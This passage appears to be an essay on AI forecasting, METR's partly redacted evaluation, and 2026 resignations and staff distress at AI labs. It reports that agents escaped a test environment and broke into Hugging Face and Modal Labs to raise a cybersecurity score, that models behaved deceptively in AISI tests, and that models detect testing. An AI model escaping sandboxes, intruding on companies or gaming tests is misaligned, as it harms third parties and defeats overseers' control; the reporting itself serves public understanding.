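|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | End of 2026 | METR's time horizon | 15 to 40 hours for the middle 60% |
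| *AI 2027* model, August 2026 | November 2026 | Speed-up of AI progress due to AI | Under 4% for 1.7 or more |
| Amodei, early 2025 | 2026 at the earliest | Unclear, as AGI has many definitions | None given |
| LeCun, early 2025 | None | Unclear, as developers also change how they train models | None given |

Because Amodei said "could," he can claim he was accurate whatever happens. LeCun's forecast has no specific year by which it would be proved wrong, but his earlier bet against language models has a 2028 deadline.

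Sceptics who revise their views in public are harder to find, though de Neufville did so about AI forecasters. Others, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, have explained why they did not change theirs. According to Tadepalli, people with long timelines mostly doubt that an AI that is superb at AI research will quickly become superb at everything else, since that may require data from the outside world, and METR's report has no evidence on that step. This is a legitimate reason not to update, but it would be more convincing if those who give it also named a result and a date that would change their minds.

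### A checked proof and a redacted report

In the same autumn, computer scientists gave up a much older belief within days. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a set of on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ possible settings. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of switches. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) that hundreds of papers had assumed it.

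On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted a hypothesis that researchers had relied on to show that other problems were hard. OpenAI published its proof, which the program Lean had checked line by line, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The headline of AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) sums up how scientists reacted. Their regret is understandable, because the results that relied on the hypothesis had lost their support. But the researchers who proved them had no reason to be embarrassed, since most of the field had shared the assumption and a theorem that begins "if the hypothesis is true" is still valid.

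METR's report could not settle anything in the same way, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. Outsiders therefore had to decide how far to trust METR.

Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to a "fast" picture of AI, which made a speed-up of 1.7 by now 40% likely, and a 90% chance to a slower picture, which made it 4% likely. If the reader could confirm the speed-up, the fast picture would rise from 10% to 53%:

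(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 0.53

Suppose the reader has only METR's word, and thinks METR would report such a speed-up 90% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The reader's probability for the fast picture then rises only to 19%. If the rate of false alarms were 1%, it would rise to 47%. Even a modest chance of error makes a report of something surprising much weaker evidence. The chance of error is close to zero for a proof that a computer has checked.

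METR has earned some trust on this subject. In May 2026 it reviewed what Anthropic had written about the risks of automated research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). One complaint was that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and badly framed to show much. METR had seen unpublished material then too, including an internal review and the survey's questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). An evaluator that has publicly criticised a company's evidence is less likely to repeat what the company wants to hear. But readers still can't check whether METR overlooked something, such as the growth in experimental computing power.

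### Keeping score without punishing precision

The norm behind these cases is to give a prediction a date and a number, score it, and correct it in public. It worked well for Cotra and AI Futures Project, who could say exactly how surprised they were. AI Futures Project went further by inviting sceptics to bet against its *AI 2027* forecast. Many did, and a bet requires both sides to agree in advance on what would count as losing.

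The norm has the unfair side effect of giving critics errors to quote from people who publish numbers, while people who stay vague are never shown to be wrong. Readers can counter this by treating a refusal to give a date or a probability as a weakness in a forecast. American adults surveyed by Ebersole and colleagues did something similar when they rated Researcher X worst for publishing a result and never checking it.

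Corrections should be scored too. In 2025, *AI 2027* moved its forecast to later dates. The change looked responsible at the time, but the forecasters now think it took them further from the truth. Someone who changes their forecast after every new model will sometimes be right, so the full series of forecasts is better evidence of skill than the latest one.

Scoring a forecast also requires a measure that will still be useful at the deadline and evidence that other people can see. Forecasters can name a substitute test in advance in case the original becomes too easy. A company with good reasons to keep evidence secret could agree with the evaluator on a date to publish it. For example, Anthropic's 2026 research methods will probably be of little use to competitors by 2029, and outsiders could then check whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly.

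## The resignations and distress of autumn 2026

Outsiders could not verify much of what METR reported about Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, but the company's staff could see a good deal of it directly. Two months before METR's report, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Colleagues who stayed replied publicly that he was right about the danger.

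### From the break-ins to the resignations

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic made a similar announcement about a week later, and PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some evaluations. In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed an incident in which models from both companies had behaved in "novel and potentially deceptive" ways during its cyber tests, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026).

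| Date in 2026 | What happened next |
|---|---|
| 28 July | More than 1,200 laboratory employees publish a statement on pacing AI |
| Second half of August | Josh Engels leaves Google DeepMind and Joe Benton leaves Anthropic |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and posts his reasons |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for a slower pace |
| 22 September | The *Financial Times* reports distress among AISI staff |

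Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. *Anthropic Was Meant to Be the More Responsible AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that he had left OpenAI earlier in the year because he expected Anthropic to be more careful. Now he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that he was leaving the industry. His posts had 169 million views within five days. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts this at 28 times the number for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. A view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people he persuaded.

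Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. (paddo gives the period as "this decade", which has only about four years left, but Hubinger's ten years run to 2036.) Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, agreed that extinction was possible within a few years. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) includes both replies.

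Engels and Benton went to METR. Engels had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026). Benton, who had led the scalable-oversight team before Marks, thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face partly by luck. Both men had already left when Coxon posted, though some news reports made them sound like his followers. Benton says in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he had always meant to write about his decision, and that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more now.

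### What Coxon and Amodei disagreed about

Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and in his essay of 12 September he called for slower AI development so that safety work could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, said they agreed with Amodei. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). None of these people announced that he would stop building more capable models.

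paddo concludes that if the chief executive agrees with the man who quit, they can't have been disagreeing about the facts. That is mostly right. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, though he expected the pressure to make it cut corners later. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also stresses that he did not call the safety work fake.

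Coxon accepts much of the companies' reason for carrying on. In a BBC interview, he said that a slowdown would work only if China joined it, because otherwise the lead would pass to whoever kept going (The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026)). Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Every company might be safer if all of them slowed down, but each loses ground by slowing down, whatever the others do.

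They disagree about what a company in that position is entitled to do. Amodei's company stays in the race and tries to be the most careful company in it. Coxon thinks it is arrogant for a company to assume it can control the outcome, and he doesn't think private companies should make this decision alone. Their disagreement also depends on how much worse rivals would behave if Anthropic stopped. Coxon told Mills that there was "maybe excessive paranoia" at the company about OpenAI and China, and that this helped people justify pressing ahead. He had worked at OpenAI, so he was in a better position than most to judge the part about OpenAI.

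### Earlier departures over risk

People who left OpenAI because they wanted to put safety first founded Anthropic in 2021. More people left OpenAI in 2024. Leike, who had jointly led its team on controlling superhuman AI, moved to Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, left that April after he "lost hope that they would act responsibly", he told reporters (New York Post (2024)).

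OpenAI's exit agreement at the time included a promise never to criticise the company, and employees who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. When the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce them and released former employees from the promise. In June a group of current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies to end such agreements, give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts, and protect staff who speak publicly after other routes have failed.

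In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to The Decoder. He resigned months before the break-ins, so they can't fully explain why people left.

Some researchers left over other dangers. Several Google employees said they had resigned because of an April 2026 deal that lets the American military use the company's AI (Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026)). Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, spent months trying to stop the deal from inside the company. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes lobbying Jeff Dean, then the chief scientist, over lunch and drafting a framework that nobody evaluated. He writes that senior managers insisted Google would not give in, and that the company then quietly signed the deal.

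### How departures change a laboratory

A worried employee can stay and keep quiet, stay and object, or leave. Benton left to make sure the public knew about the risks. He pointed out that outsiders learned of the Hugging Face attack only because the agents had reached the public internet (刘, 2026, in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*). People who stay can answer that they see unreleased models and influence how the company trains them, and that someone less concerned would take their jobs if they left.

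Resignations can change a laboratory's average estimate of risk even if nobody changes their mind. In an invented team of ten whose estimates of P(doom) are 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 25, 40 and 60%, the average is about 18%. If the two most worried people resign, the average falls to about 10%. A new employee who asks around will then hear estimates that average roughly half what they did before, and will meet nobody on the team who puts the risk above 25%. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often its best critics and are also among the first to leave.

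The loss matters less if the people who left can still see the evidence and their former colleagues still listen to them. METR is a fairly good place for this because, according to 刘, it has access to the strongest internal models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Coxon went somewhere without that access. He reached far more people than Benton did, but he will know less each month about what he is criticising.

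Employees who stay silent keep the range of opinion nominally wide, but nobody else benefits from it. Hubinger's public reply was more useful because it showed junior staff at Anthropic that an employee, at least one as senior as he is, can put the risk of extinction above 10% and say the company has no plan.

### The employees' statement

The statement of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,224 signatures by the following day. The signatories said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of progress, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

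That restraint allowed people with very different views to sign. The blogger thezvi collected some of their reasons in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. A third OpenAI signatory opposed stopping at all.

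Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's institute, considered the wording too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising its potential to improve commutes. thezvi agreed that the statement was vague about extinction but thought the vagueness was deliberate and worth accepting to get more people to sign.

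The statement is weaker evidence of dissent than it looks. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, Amodei signed it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories were lobbying Washington with their employers' approval, which takes much less courage than Turner's campaign did.

The signatures were also unevenly distributed. thezvi quotes a count from the evening of publication, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

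| Company | Share of staff who signed | Staff | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Anthropic had about a fifth of the three companies' staff but half of the signatures. Most employees signed nothing, but they may still be worried. Many work in sales or administration, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people.

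### Why the insiders are afraid

Over several months, VandeHei and Allen had heard dozens of people who see models before the public does sound increasingly frightened, and they think it would be reckless to ignore them. Coxon told Mills that models now recognise when someone is testing them, which had gone from science fiction to "a daily fact" of the work. But VandeHei and Allen admit that outsiders cannot check warnings this vague. 刘 adds that many of the alarming behaviours appeared in tests that researchers had designed to provoke them. That objection is not enough to dismiss the July break-ins, because the companies whose systems the agents entered had not agreed to be part of a test.

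If private evidence were the main cause of the fear, people with access to similar models should be about equally afraid. But staff at Anthropic signed the statement at five times the rate of staff at DeepMind. Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not taken the danger to heart, while those at Anthropic understood it well and raced anyway. Most likely, Anthropic attracts people who were already worried, who then spend their days with one another. Engels had long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20%, so the summer's events confirmed a fear he already had.

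The signature counts suggest that staff did not form their views independently, but they don't show that the staff are wrong, because a close community can spread a true belief as easily as a false one. The dates also don't show that fear spread from Coxon to the other two men who left, although all three may have been reacting to the same incidents and conversations.

Critics have a third explanation, that companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that only they can afford to obey. Coxon is a poor example. He resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Mills that he had nothing left to gain from its valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he attacked OpenAI as well. Robert O'Callahan, who signed the employees' statement, says the signatories he knows are sincere. He also suspects that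 people who allege ulterior motives are partly afraid themselves (*Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan 2026), but this is also a claim about motives and is no easier to check.

Companies can benefit from sincere statements. Anthropic looks more trustworthy when its staff are candid, and reporters have less conflict to write about when a chief executive agrees with his critic.

Marks said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", but this pattern fits every explanation for the concern. Senior employees see more of the secret results. They also own more shares, and many joined when the company was small and full of people who feared AI. A better test would ask laboratory staff and outside experts the same written question about risk, then show the outsiders what the staff have seen and ask them again. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 2% chance that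 AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, far below Hubinger's figure for AI killing everyone by 2036. The panel answered before the break-ins, and nobody knows how much of that gap access to the models would close.

Sceptics mostly questioned Coxon's competence. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed the warnings outright, and LeCun spoke of paranoia. Delangue has a point, because knowing how to train a model doesn't tell anyone how governments would respond to a dangerous one. But the same point applies to people who run chip companies, and much less to Hubinger, whose job is to study whether models can be controlled. Delangue, whose company the agents had hacked, later offered to help with some of Amodei's proposals.

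### How strong the evidence of distress is

The *Financial Times* report covered the people who test the models as well as those who build them. According to 이's (2026) summary in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가*, several AISI employees had taken leave for mental-health reasons or had professional counselling. Four unnamed people linked this to intense testing before new models came out and to how fast AI was spreading and improving.

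Those are two different causes, and the first is ordinary overwork. "Several" is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people would normally be away. If 2% of a 250-person organisation takes such leave in a typical year, that is five people. The report is decent evidence that some testers were suffering, but weak evidence of why.

Coxon's account of his colleagues is more dramatic but second-hand. He told the BBC that some were thinking of buying rural property in case society became unstable. Someone who buys property for that reason is probably sincere, since it costs a lot of money, but Coxon said only that his colleagues were considering it.

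Spencer Greenberg, who studies psychology, has discussed survey data from 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. Of these, 68% had trouble switching off from work, 59% reported burnout and 29% reported hopelessness or depression, though few seemed to have a clinical disorder. About 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was small and self-selected, and not everyone in it worked on AI. The figures are not clearly worse than those for young scientists in general. When *Nature* surveyed more than 7,600 postdoctoral researchers in 2020, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental-health concerns. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to assume that fear of extinction causes most of the strain. There seems to be no clinical study of AI researchers that could separate the effects of that fear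 from the ordinary strain of research.

Burnout also affected DeepMind that summer, and Fortune (2026) linked it to stalled models and missed deadlines. Several of DeepMind's leading researchers left for competitors, so they presumably didn't leave because they wanted AI to slow down.

Distress does not discredit a person's judgement about AI, but it can lead to mistakes. A frightened tester may see danger where there is none, and an exhausted one may miss a real fault. Managers therefore have good reason to reduce the strain, whatever they think about the risk of extinction.

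### What happened to the work

The clearest effect is that METR gained two experienced safety researchers and two companies lost one each. Anthropic has continued the work that Benton led, with Marks now in charge. Losing Coxon can hardly have slowed a company with more than 5,000 employees. AISI probably suffered more, because it needs its testers most in the weeks before a release. However, it has not published how many tests it delayed or cut short.

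Commitments to outside evaluation grew stronger. Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to its models on the same terms as its own staff. By the end of September AI companies were discussing whether to audit each other, and by mid-October six had signed an accord with the White House, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. The resignations may have hastened these steps, but the break-ins had already given companies and governments a reason to act.

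METR's new recruits know where to look for problems inside a laboratory, but they will be judging the work of former colleagues and friends. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also came from OpenAI. Evaluators drawn from the same small community may share its fears and blind spots, so it would help to have at least one evaluation organization that hires people from aviation, medicine or banking.

### Protecting people who disagree

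Most whistleblower laws would not have helped Coxon. They protect people who report a crime or a hidden danger, whereas he objected to a strategy that his employer describes openly. California's SB 53, an AI safety law signed in September 2025, forbids developers from punishing staff who report a serious risk of catastrophe. It covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing such risks, and Coxon's job was to train models.

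Companies could go further than the law. They could stop making employees' shares conditional on silence, as OpenAI stopped doing after the dispute in 2024, and let those who resign over safety keep the shares they have earned so far. They could also let staff take confidential technical concerns to an evaluator such as METR. Laboratories have legitimate secrets, including security flaws that criminals could use, so telling someone qualified in private is safer than publishing a post that gets 169 million views.

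Turner found that permission to speak is not enough. He reached some of the most senior people at Google, but by his account nobody ever assessed his proposal. A company that takes dissent seriously would have to answer a written objection in writing by a fixed date and keep the answer where an outside reviewer could read it.

Protection also has to cover people who think the danger is exaggerated. Anthropic's chief executive, several co-founders and the heads of important teams have said publicly that they are worried. A junior researcher there who thinks extinction is a fantasy may find it harder to say so than Hubinger found it to say the opposite. The names on the employees' statement are public, so colleagues can see who didn't sign. An anonymous survey run by an outsider, with the same questions every year, would show how many people privately disagree with their managers in either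 direction. Comparing the answers of people who later resign with those of people who stay would also show whether a laboratory is losing its most worried people.
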